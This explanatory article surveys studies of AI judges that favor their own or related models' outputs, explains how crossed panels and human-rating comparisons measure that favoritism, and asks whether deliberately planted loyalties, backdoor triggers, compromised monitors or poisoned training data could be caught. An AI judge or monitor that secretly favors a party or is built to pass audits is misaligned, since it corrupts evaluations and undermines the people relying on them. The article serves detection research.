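# Self-preference and provider favoritism in AI judges, and what they show about deliberate favoritism

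## What an AI judge is, and what it would mean for one to be loyal

An AI judge is a language model that people use to score, rank or choose between pieces of text, usually text that other language models wrote. This practice is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), a name that comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng and colleagues wanted a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human raters matched one another.

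However, most of the recent AI judges that researchers have tested show some preference for their own answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found this preference in models that judge images and text together. As far as anyone knows, no developer created it on purpose. But a developer, an employee or an intruder could deliberately train a judge to favor one party, and research on accidental favoritism offers some evidence on whether people would notice this and whether they could correct it.

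### From prompt to verdict

Most judges are general-purpose chat models working from a prompt. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of how outsiders can copy a judge's abilities, the prompt typically contains the user's question, one or more candidate answers, the judging criteria and sometimes extra material such as a reference answer. This extra material can make a judge much more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing it each pair in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with a plain prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution.

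Suppose a retailer wants to automate part of its customer service. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. Two AI assistants each draft a reply. One runs on a model from Alder, an invented developer, and the other runs on a model from its rival, Birch. The retailer writes a prompt that contains the customer's message and both replies and asks which reply is more accurate, complete and polite. It sends the prompt to an AI judge, whose answer is the verdict.

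Some prompts require very little output, such as the one in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which tells the judge to return only the letter A or B, with no explanation. A prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) asks for a short explanation and a rating of each answer from 1 to 9, and tells the judge not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants. An explanation at least gives the retailer something to check. If the judge returns only a letter, the retailer would need the probabilities the model assigned to A and to B to see how close the choice was.

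Four formats cover most uses. For a single score, the judge reads the Alder reply alone and gives it, say, 4 out of 5. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, describes scoring as the most widely adopted format. In a pairwise choice, the judge reads both replies and names the better one or declares a tie. Another survey, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), cites evidence that judges agree with people more closely in pairwise choices than in scoring. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of candidates, and ten assistants make 45 pairs for every customer message. In a full ranking, the judge avoids these separate comparisons by ordering all ten replies at once. A yes-or-no rubric splits the question into checks, such as whether the reply offers a refund and whether it gives the right deadline for returning the kettle.

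The format limits what a judge can express. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges evaluate the same 15,406 answers in five formats. Accept-or-reject verdicts left several answers tied for first place in 77–78% of prompts, compared with 40–47% for scores from 0 to 100. The judges gave mostly multiples of five, so the 101-value scale worked like a scale with only 7 to 12 values. A slight lean toward Alder could therefore have no effect on an accept-or-reject verdict unless the reply was near the threshold, but still decide a pairwise choice between two replies of nearly equal quality.

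### Where verdicts go

AI judges' verdicts are most visible on leaderboards. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes a test of 220 knowledge-work tasks in which a panel of judges compares submissions in pairs. The company turns the results into Elo ratings, which chess also uses. Its *All evaluations* describes another test that combines pass-or-fail checks with pairwise comparisons. On a standard Elo scale, if a judge's bias alone makes a model win 55% of its comparisons against an equally good rival, that model ends up about 35 points ahead.

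A bias of that size can change the order of a leaderboard. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of openly available models and found that a family's answers gained an average of 6.7 percentage points of support when the judge came from the same family. They compared this gain with the gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that ranks chat models by win rate. The median gap was 1.09 points, and the gain was larger than eight of the nine gaps. They note that the comparison only gives a sense of scale, because they did not rerun AlpacaEval with their own judges.

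Verdicts also shape new models. A developer can have a judge pick the best examples from a large pool and train a model on those. Gondara and colleagues had a judge score answers from 1 to 5 and used the scores to select training data, keeping half of the prompts. A small model trained on that selection won 5 to 11 more comparisons in every hundred than one trained on a random selection. Developers also use models to supply the reward signal, a number that determines which of its answers a model in training learns to repeat. Some use a reward model, a judge that has learned its criteria from examples and usually returns a score with no explanation. The new model then learns any lean the judge has and keeps it after the judge is no longer used.

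According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, people still make release decisions. But AI agents (models that carry out tasks independently) already summarize, filter and analyze the results of safety evaluations, so those people rely partly on information a model has selected. Monitoring is even more automated. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. They calculate that people review about 0.0001% of the activity, or less. If a monitor were slightly lenient toward one kind of agent, it would change which 50 transcripts people read, and they wouldn't read enough of the others to notice.

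### Four kinds of favoritism

Suppose the retailer's judge is an Alder model and it picks the Alder reply. The choice may be favoritism, or the Alder reply may be better. To tell which, we need a reference score, an outside measure of quality such as a human vote, an expert rating or a checked solution. Favoritism is the part of the judge's preference that the reference score doesn't explain.

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. In the example, the model that wrote the Alder reply also judges it, and ranks it above a Birch reply that experienced service staff consider just as good. If the staff considered the Birch reply better, the choice would be harmful self-preference, because the judge would have picked its own answer over a better one.

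Family preference is the same tendency applied to other models from the judge's developer or model line, as when a large Alder model overrates a small one's reply. Awuni and colleagues isolated it by never letting a judge grade its own output. They used a crossed panel, a design in which every judge rates every model's output, so that different judges' ratings of the same answer can be compared.

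Provider favoritism is any systematic bias toward one developer's models, products or interests, whether or not that developer made the judge. A Birch judge that overrates Alder replies shows it, and so does a judge that gives extra credit to replies recommending Alder's shopping app. Preference leakage can cause it. This happens when a judge favors a model because that model was trained on data produced by the judge or a related model. If Birch trained its assistant on conversations written by an Alder model, an Alder judge might overrate the Birch reply.

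All of these can be unplanted, arising without anyone's intent. Evaluator loyalty is always planted, meaning that someone deliberately trained the judge to serve a particular person or organization. An Alder executive might have ordered it, or an outsider might have slipped examples into the training data. Either way, the retailer sees an Alder reply win.

"Loyalty" has an older meaning in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent owes loyalty to its principal, the person it acts for, and the benefits of its work must go to that person. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent whose platform has secretly instructed it to favor certain sellers, even when they charge more. The customer is supposed to be the principal, but the platform gets the benefit. A judge with evaluator loyalty would put the retailer in the customer's place. Its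 loyalty would be trained into the model itself, though, while the shopping agent's instruction is in a prompt that the platform could delete.

### Position bias and token likelihood

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If the retailer always lists the Alder reply first, a judge that favors first answers will seem to favor Alder. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times. The winner often changes with the order. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues ran, it changed for 55.4% of pairs. The direction of the bias also varies by judge. Gondara and colleagues showed each of their judges an answer beside an identical copy of itself, so the only sensible verdict was a tie. Two judges called a tie at least 95% of the time. The third did so only 42% of the time and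 strongly favored whichever copy came first. Asking twice discards any real favoritism on pairs whose winner changes, because those pairs are counted as ties.

Token likelihood is how probable a model finds a text, word piece by word piece. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a token), so one can feed it a finished reply and record how expected each token was given the ones before it. The average of the logarithms of those probabilities measures how familiar the text is to the model:

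(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token N | all earlier tokens)]

Values closer to zero mean more familiar text. Awuni and colleagues measured an average of −0.69 when judge and writer belonged to the same family and −1.38 when they did not, or typical token probabilities of about one half and one quarter. An Alder judge may therefore predict an Alder reply more easily even when the prompt doesn't identify its writer.

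### Where the two ideas come from

Research on self-preference goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology. They compared each model's win rate under different AI judges with its win rate among human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Because they had little data and the differences were small, they could not tell whether the bias existed. They added that a cleaner test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

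The idea of a planted loyalty comes from writing on how AI could be used to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group could use AI to take control of a country, and they counted hidden loyalties in AI systems among the main dangers. Kwon and colleagues turned the idea into a research program in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). By their definition, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. They call the hidden beneficiary the principal. The definition excludes loyalties that a developer publishes, which customers and regulators can at least see and contest, and harmful aims that a model picks up without anyone intending them.

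In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their own paper, Kwon and colleagues classify such loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and how much freedom the model has in choosing how to act on them. A judge that can return only A or B has almost no such freedom, because it can change only its verdict. The range of situations that activate its loyalty can still run from one secret phrase to every comparison in which the principal has a stake. Kwon and colleagues also warn that an attacker with access to the training process could compromise the monitor meant to catch a disloyal model, and they urge governments to obtain evaluation tools from a different source than the systems being evaluated.

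It also cites a case that shows how hard it can be to infer intent from behavior. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origins.

### The question, and five points of comparison

If someone trained a judge to favor one party, people might notice in ordinary use, by comparing its judgments with human ratings, or through an audit, an organized search for an undisclosed tendency in a model. They might correct the favoritism by retraining the judge, or by withholding the information it would need to favor that party. Blinding, for example, hides from the judge which model wrote each answer.

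Detecting a bias and protecting against it can each be done without the other. Reversing the order of the answers protects the retailer from position bias even if nobody has checked which position the judge prefers. An auditor might also establish that a judge favors Alder without finding a way to stop it.

Evidence about unplanted favoritism applies to planted favoritism only to the extent that the two are similar. They may differ in what the judge favors, how often it does so, what triggers the favoritism, who benefits, and whether anyone hides it.

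Self-preference and family preference depend on who wrote a text. A planted loyalty could depend on anything its principal cares about, such as whether a reply sends the customer to Alder's shopping app, regardless of who wrote it. Frequency also matters because most studies report averages, which rare favoritism barely changes. A judge that wrongly favors Alder in one comparison in 200 raises Alder's win rate by only half a percentage point, but those few comparisons might decide a contract.

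*AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes planted tendencies largely by what triggers them. A systematic bias appears regardless of context, and IAPS considers it the least worrying because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. A backdoor stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears. A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger phrase because the model works out when its principal's interests are at stake. IAPS thinks current models lack the awareness and agency for this but may acquire them soon. When favoritism is unplanted, nobody chose the trigger, and it may be as diffuse as familiar phrasing.

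When an Alder judge accidentally overrates Alder replies, Alder benefits, so anyone who knows who made the judge knows to check whether it favors Alder. A deliberately planted loyalty could benefit someone with no visible tie to the judge, such as a Birch investor or a foreign government. Whoever planted it also has a reason to hide it, and can train the judge to pass the tests it is likely to face.

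## Studies that give the same answer to many judges

Reference scores are expensive to collect, but a crossed panel, in which several judges score the same reply, can partly replace them. Suppose the retailer sends the Alder reply to an Alder judge, a Birch judge and judges from several other developers. If the Alder judge gives it 5 out of 5 and the others average 4, the extra point comes from the Alder judge rather than the quality of the reply, because all the judges read the same words.

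The extra point isn't necessarily favoritism, because the Alder judge may give everyone an extra point. Researchers therefore split each score into parts:

score = overall average + judge's leniency + candidate's strength + interaction

The interaction is the part of a judge's score for a candidate that remains after accounting for the judge's leniency and the candidate's strength. Self-preference is a positive interaction between a judge and its own output. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientists' requests, isolates it with two subtractions. The first subtracts a judge's scores for other candidates from its scores for itself, which removes leniency because a lenient judge raises both. The second subtracts the same difference calculated from the other judges' scores, which removes strength.

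Skipping the correction for leniency can change a finding. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of judges that rate how psychologically safe chatbots are, had Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude score the same answers. Gemini scored its own answers 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, while GPT-5 and Claude each scored their own about 0.12 points lower. The study interprets this as favoritism by Gemini alone. But the average score Gemini gave was 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT-5 and 3.67 for Claude. If those averages use the same scale, Gemini scored about 0.70 points higher than the other two overall, which accounts for all but 0.29 points of the gap on its own answers. Claude scored 0.64 points lower than the others overall but only 0.12 points lower on its own answers, so it scored itself about half a point higher than its usual strictness would predict.

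### How a strong model makes its judge look biased

Model strength causes a similar error, which Awuni and colleagues worked out in detail. They used four model families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. One judge from each family compared answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw all six pairings of the families in both orders, which gave 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

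Every comparison distributes one point. An answer that wins in both orders gets the whole point, and if the winner changes with the order, each answer gets half. A judge's support for a family is the average number of points it gives that family's answers. Since a judge can't give out more than one point per comparison, its support for the four families always averages 0.5. This removes leniency from the equation:

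support = 0.5 + S + I

S is the family's strength and I is its interaction with the judge. Both are deviations from an average, so the strengths of the four families add up to zero. The interactions add up to zero across the four families for each judge and across the four judges for each family.

The obvious way to measure a judge's bias is to compare its support for its own family with its support for the other three. Its support for its own family is 0.5 + S + I. The other three strengths must add up to −S and its other three interactions to −I, so its average support for the other families is 0.5 − (S + I)/3. Subtracting gives:

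(4/3) × (S + I)

This mixes strength with favoritism. A completely fair judge from a strong family would seem biased because it would correctly prefer its family's answers, while bias in a judge from a weak family could go unnoticed.

The alternative is to choose one family and compare the judges. A family's answers are equally strong whoever reads them, so the other three judges' average support for it is 0.5 + S − I/3. Subtracting this from the related judge's support, 0.5 + S + I, gives:

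(4/3) × I

The lift excludes the effect of strength, which is (4/3) × S. Adding that effect to the lift gives the result of the first method. The table shows how much difference excluding it makes.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift (comparing judges) | Strength effect | Result of comparing families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.084 | +0.160 |
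| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | −0.026 | +0.058 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.023 | +0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.080 | −0.004 |

Qwen and Yi favored their own families equally, but the first method made Qwen look like the most biased judge and Yi look fair. Qwen wrote the strongest answers in the panel and Yi the weakest, and the first method counted that difference as bias. Across the four families, its results correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

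Raw score gaps are misleading for newer models too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores ten judges gave their own output with the scores they gave other models' output. The gaps ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen 3.6 model, but the apparent self-preference largely disappeared once the analysis controlled for quality and other differences.

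### How reliable the 6.7-point lift is

Awuni and colleagues found an average lift of 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. The direction of the lift is much more certain than its size. When they repeated the analysis in 72 ways, changing the prompts, the size of the judges and the treatment of ties, the lift was always positive but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing only the Qwen judge reduced the lift to 3.7 points.

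Position bias is one reason the size is hard to estimate. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain Gemma's rate, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer about 88% of the time would be expected to reach Gemma's rate. The lift was 21.1 points when the analysis kept only pairs where the order made no difference, and so excluded ties that could hide a preference. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as a better estimate, because selecting those pairs gives consistent judges such as Qwen much more weight than Gemma.

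Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human labels. Two researchers who didn't know which models had written the answers agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and 248 of those had verdicts from all four judges. In a statistical model of the judges' choices, the coefficient for a judge being from the same family as the model that wrote an answer was 0.370, which means about 45% higher odds that the judge favored that answer. When they added the human verdict, the coefficient was 0.382. They conclude that quality doesn't explain the effect.

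But the crossed design nearly guarantees this result. For every pair, one judge is related to the first writer, one to the second and two to neither. The answer people preferred therefore gives no information about which judge is related to its writer, so adding the human preference to the model can hardly change the coefficient. The labels would be more informative if they were used to test whether the related judge or the unrelated ones came closer to the human verdict.

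The coefficient did fall, by 61% from 0.299 to 0.116, when Awuni and colleagues included how predictable each judge found the two answers, measured by token likelihood. Judges thus tend to favor text from related models where they also find it familiar. This doesn't establish that familiarity causes the favoritism, since something else could make a text both easier to predict and more appealing. Testing that requires experiments that change how familiar an answer is without changing its quality.

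The lift affects who wins. A panel with one judge related to a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel of all four judges in 18.5% of comparisons. All four families date from 2024, though, and companies now use much more capable models as judges.

### Eight newer models and 620 clinical questions

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, shown in random order without model names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from best to worst.

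Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank an answer gets from its own model with the average rank it gets from the others:

D(j, q) = [sum of r(k, q, j) over all judges k except j] / (J − 1) − r(j, q, j)

Here r(k, q, j) is the rank that judge k gives model j's answer to question q, and J is the number of judges, which is eight. If the other seven judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 4 − 2 = +2 places.

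All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it depended little on how good a model's answers were. The two Qwen models wrote the lowest-ranked answers in the panel, but each still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

Part of each gap comes from the other judges' self-preference. When a judge ranks its own answer higher, it pushes the other seven down, which makes the models that wrote them look more biased. If every judge favored itself equally, this would account for one eighth of the 1.22 places.

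Ansari and colleagues calculated two other measures. Answer Score Bias is the score a judge gives its own answer minus the average score from the other judges. Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own.

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Answer Score Bias (0–5 scale) | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
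| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | +0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above almost 94% of competing answers. Terra probably grades strictly and gave the other answers even lower scores, although the judges' rankings did not have to follow their scores. If a hospital used Terra to pass or fail answers one at a time, Terra's own answers would do worse than under another judge, but they would do better if the hospital used Terra to rank answers.

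Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first almost every time but barely inflated their scores. By win rate it is the most biased judge, but most of those wins may be deserved, because the other judges also ranked Opus highest overall. Its rank bias of +0.97 was close to the maximum possible. A win rate of 99.4% puts its answers at an average rank of about 1.04 in its own rankings, and adding 0.97 gives an average of about 2.0 from the other judges. An answer that others place second can move up only one place. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged about 4.7 with the other judges, so they had much more room to rise. Opus's lower rank bias therefore doesn't show that it is less biased than Sol.

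Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's verdict on its own answer, so it can't isolate family preference. But if models favored only themselves, averaging their self-preference with a sibling's neutral verdict would give roughly 0.6 places. If the reported figure is a simple average of the two judges, siblings must also have favored each other by more than a place. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol may have favored its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna, ranking it second of nine models while both other judges ranked it fourth.

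Neither the criteria nor the models' names explain the bias. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, the average bias was +1.26 places, and only the smaller Qwen model stopped showing a clear preference. When they saw which model had written each answer, on 200 questions, the average fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. The judges evidently favor their own work even when they don't see names, which limits what blinding can achieve.

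The bias also appeared in 200 simulated consultations between a model and a patient but was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on conversation length. As the consultations grew from two turns to eight, the larger Qwen model fell from first to last in the overall ranking, and the win rate it gave its own work dropped from 72.6% to 29.9%. It still ranked its own consultations higher than the other judges did.

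Ansari and colleagues published their results before the blinded physician review was complete, so the results show how the judges differ from one another but not which is closest to a doctor's opinion.

### Where panels disagree about self-preference

Other panels show that self-preference varies with the judge and the task. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had eleven openly available models grade one another's answers to questions about images. Even though the judges had a reference answer, every model favored itself after corrections for leniency and ability. The average self-preference was 2.6 percentage points, and the smallest model's was 12.9. A weak model that grades itself can therefore look much closer to a strong one than it is.

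*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, found no meaningful self-preference among three judges that scored 25 models. Llama 4 Maverick ranked itself last of the 25, and its apparent self-preference came from scoring every model generously. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with three judges, self-preference was small and came mainly from the Google judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but found that Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

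Someone looking for a planted loyalty would have to check how judges score models from other families, not only their own. In DistressBench, the largest unexplained gap, 0.058 points, was between a judge and a model from another family. It was almost five times the largest gap for any judge's own family. With 75 combinations of judge and model, some gaps will be large by chance, and researchers studying self-preference have little reason to investigate them. But if someone had trained an Alder judge to favor Birch, the evidence would be a gap of this kind.

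Deliberate favoritism would be harder to detect if it were rare. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, the margin of error for a single family was nearly three points in either direction, which would easily hide the half-point effect of a judge that deliberately shows favoritism once in 200 comparisons.

### When every judge has the same bias

A crossed panel can reveal a judge that differs from the others, but not a bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives Alder replies an undeserved 5 percentage points, comparing the judges' support for Alder shows no difference between them. In the formula for support, the 5 points become part of S, so Alder looks stronger than it is.

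With only two judges, even a difference between them is hard to interpret. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use their memories of a user, had two judges, one of them a GPT model. When both reached a decision on a pair, they disagreed on 51% of the pairs written by GPT and 28% of the others. The GPT judge may have favored text from related models, or the other judge may have underrated it. According to the study, its design cannot distinguish these explanations. Adding judges helps only if their errors are independent, because otherwise most of them can make the same mistake.

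Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, shows how large a shared bias can be. He reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the model descriptions, so he could check whether each preferred its own. On average, the models favored their own descriptions by only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. But all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. A crossed panel would therefore have found almost no favoritism, even though the models differed from human judges by 41 to 59 points.

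All five models in Żatuchin's experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and he estimates that it could not reliably detect a model's preference for its own text if that preference was smaller than about 3.4 points. He also discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question matters to his business. The data are public, however, so others can repeat his calculations.

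Judges may share a bias because they respond to the same superficial features. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) attributes much of the agreement among judges to formatting, fluency and a confident tone. The risk of shared bias seems greatest where quality is a matter of opinion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people. On two subjective criteria, the judges' agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level of agreement among the people themselves. The figure was 88% for the quality of answers to questions about culture, which are easier to verify.

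Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Ten judges provided about as much information as three or four independent ones. This redundancy was greater among the most accurate recent models, even when they came from different developers.

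This matters for evaluator loyalty because an attacker might influence several judges at once. If someone secretly trained the Alder judge to favor Birch, a panel of unaffected judges could expose the bias. But if a company that supplies training data to every developer added pro-Birch examples to that data, the judges would agree and Birch would appear to have earned its lead.

Human ratings can expose a bias that AI judges share, as long as the human raters don't share it too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, combines human ratings with a crossed panel. It measures how much more a judge favors a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same figure for six control judges. The first figure includes any bias the judges share, and the subtraction leaves only the part specific to the judge being tested.

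## Studies that compare judges with human raters

If every judge on a panel overrates Alder, the retailer needs ratings from outside the panel. It could ask experienced service staff to score the same replies on the same scale, then subtract their scores from a judge's:

judge's score − human score = judge's bias − raters' bias + noise

The quality of the reply cancels out of the difference between the two scores because both contain it. The difference still includes any bias the judges share, but it also reflects the staff's tastes. If the staff like brief replies and Birch's are long, a judge whose scores don't depend on length will seem to favor Birch.

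Noise is the random part of a rating, such as a careless vote, and it can matter even in a very large collection of ratings. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes how researchers at MIT and IBM analyzed Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, one of the top two models had lost to a far weaker one. Rankings based on AI judges were about as fragile. MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was less fragile, and the researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 ratings to change the leader.

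Collecting more votes reduces noise but does not remove the influence of voters' tastes, and a user may well vote for a confident answer that is wrong. In July 2026, Arena, the company that now runs the website, introduced a leaderboard that considers factual accuracy as well as votes.

### A regression with trained raters

Subtracting one score from another works only if judge and raters use the scale in the same way. A judge may be more lenient than the raters, or it may give a good answer and a mediocre one almost the same score. *Play Favorites*, a study from Amazon Web Services, handles both problems with a regression, a statistical method that finds the values that best fit the data:

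judge's score = a + L + b × (human score) + s + f + c + error

Here a is a constant and L is the judge's leniency. The value of b shows how strongly the judge's scores respond to differences that the human raters see. Self-preference, s, applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and family preference, f, only when another model from its family did. The last term, c, adjusts for criteria on which judges are generally stricter or more generous than people.

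The study's example uses b = 0.8 and s = 0.25 and leaves out the other terms. If the raters give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If the raters score the judge's own answers 0.3 lower than the rest on average, the judge subtracts 0.24 for quality and adds 0.25 for self-preference. The resulting gap is only 0.01, so the judge looks fair. If the raters score its own answers 0.3 higher, the gap is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, almost twice the actual bias.

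The reference scores came from an in-house team of trained raters. Three of them scored each of 5,364 answers by nine models on criteria such as completeness and helpfulness. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were near the top of the scale, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28.

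The GPT and Claude judges favored other models from their own families and, in several cases, themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overrated both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. A typical self-preference was small, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this was about as large as the difference between the best models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

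These estimates assume that the raters are unbiased and that judges and raters have the same preferences apart from the favoritism. A judge that prefers long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, would seem to favor itself. The researchers checked for this by adding length to the regression, and the estimates barely changed.

Noise in the human scores can also look like favoritism. It makes the regression underestimate b, so part of a strong model's real quality shows up as bias. This could explain some of the self-preference in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are strong models, but the weaker GPT-3.5 showed it too. The researchers also repeated the analysis with ratings from AI judges as the reference, each time leaving out the model family that supplied the ratings. They found a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend on one team of raters.

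### The DBG score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used AI judges as their main reference. They called these the gold judges and defined the DBG score as the difference between the biased judge and the gold judges:

DBG = win rate a judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judges give them

The DBG score is based on a simple model of how a judge chooses. Let δ be how much better the judge's own answer is than its rival's, and let b be the judge's bias toward its own answer. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge picks it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), which is zero if b is zero.

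Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers relative to the gold judges. In comparisons with answers from Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judges gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 percentage points. The Llama model gave Qwen a win rate of 50.0%, so using Llama's judgments as the reference would have suggested mild self-preference instead.

The size of a DBG score is harder to interpret, because the same bias has different effects on close and lopsided comparisons. With a bias of b = 0.5, a judge's chance of picking its own answer rises from 50% to 62% when the two answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when its own is much better.

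Poor judgment can also produce a high DBG score. Chen and colleagues found a score of 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. They conclude that larger models are less biased. But both models compared their answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, which the smallest model would rarely beat. A judge that picked at random would give itself a 50% win rate. If the gold judges gave it a win rate of 8%, its DBG score would be 42 points without any favoritism. The regression in *Play Favorites* is less prone to this mistake, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones gets a value of b near zero.

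The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The method assumes that their biases are small or cancel out. This assumption fails if they share a preference with the judge under test. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing models other than the gold judges, but one tested model, Gemma 2, comes from the same developer as Gemini.

The gold judges and human raters compared the same 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. The judges preferred the large model in 66% of pairs, and the human raters preferred it in 63%. They agreed on only 74% of the pairs, but most of their disagreements canceled out in the totals. Win rates can therefore be similar even when judges and human raters disagree on many pairs.

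### Twelve judges and a public vote

On September 30, 2026, Arena published an analysis of AI judges based on its users' votes. It found that the judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. This figure is relative, so if voters chose a model's answers in half of its comparisons, the same model as a judge would choose them in about 85%.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports on twelve models that judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026, including some in which the judge had written one of the answers. Most of the models favored their own answers and those of sibling models. The models also agreed with one another far more often than with the human voters. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter had picked it only 60.6% of the time.

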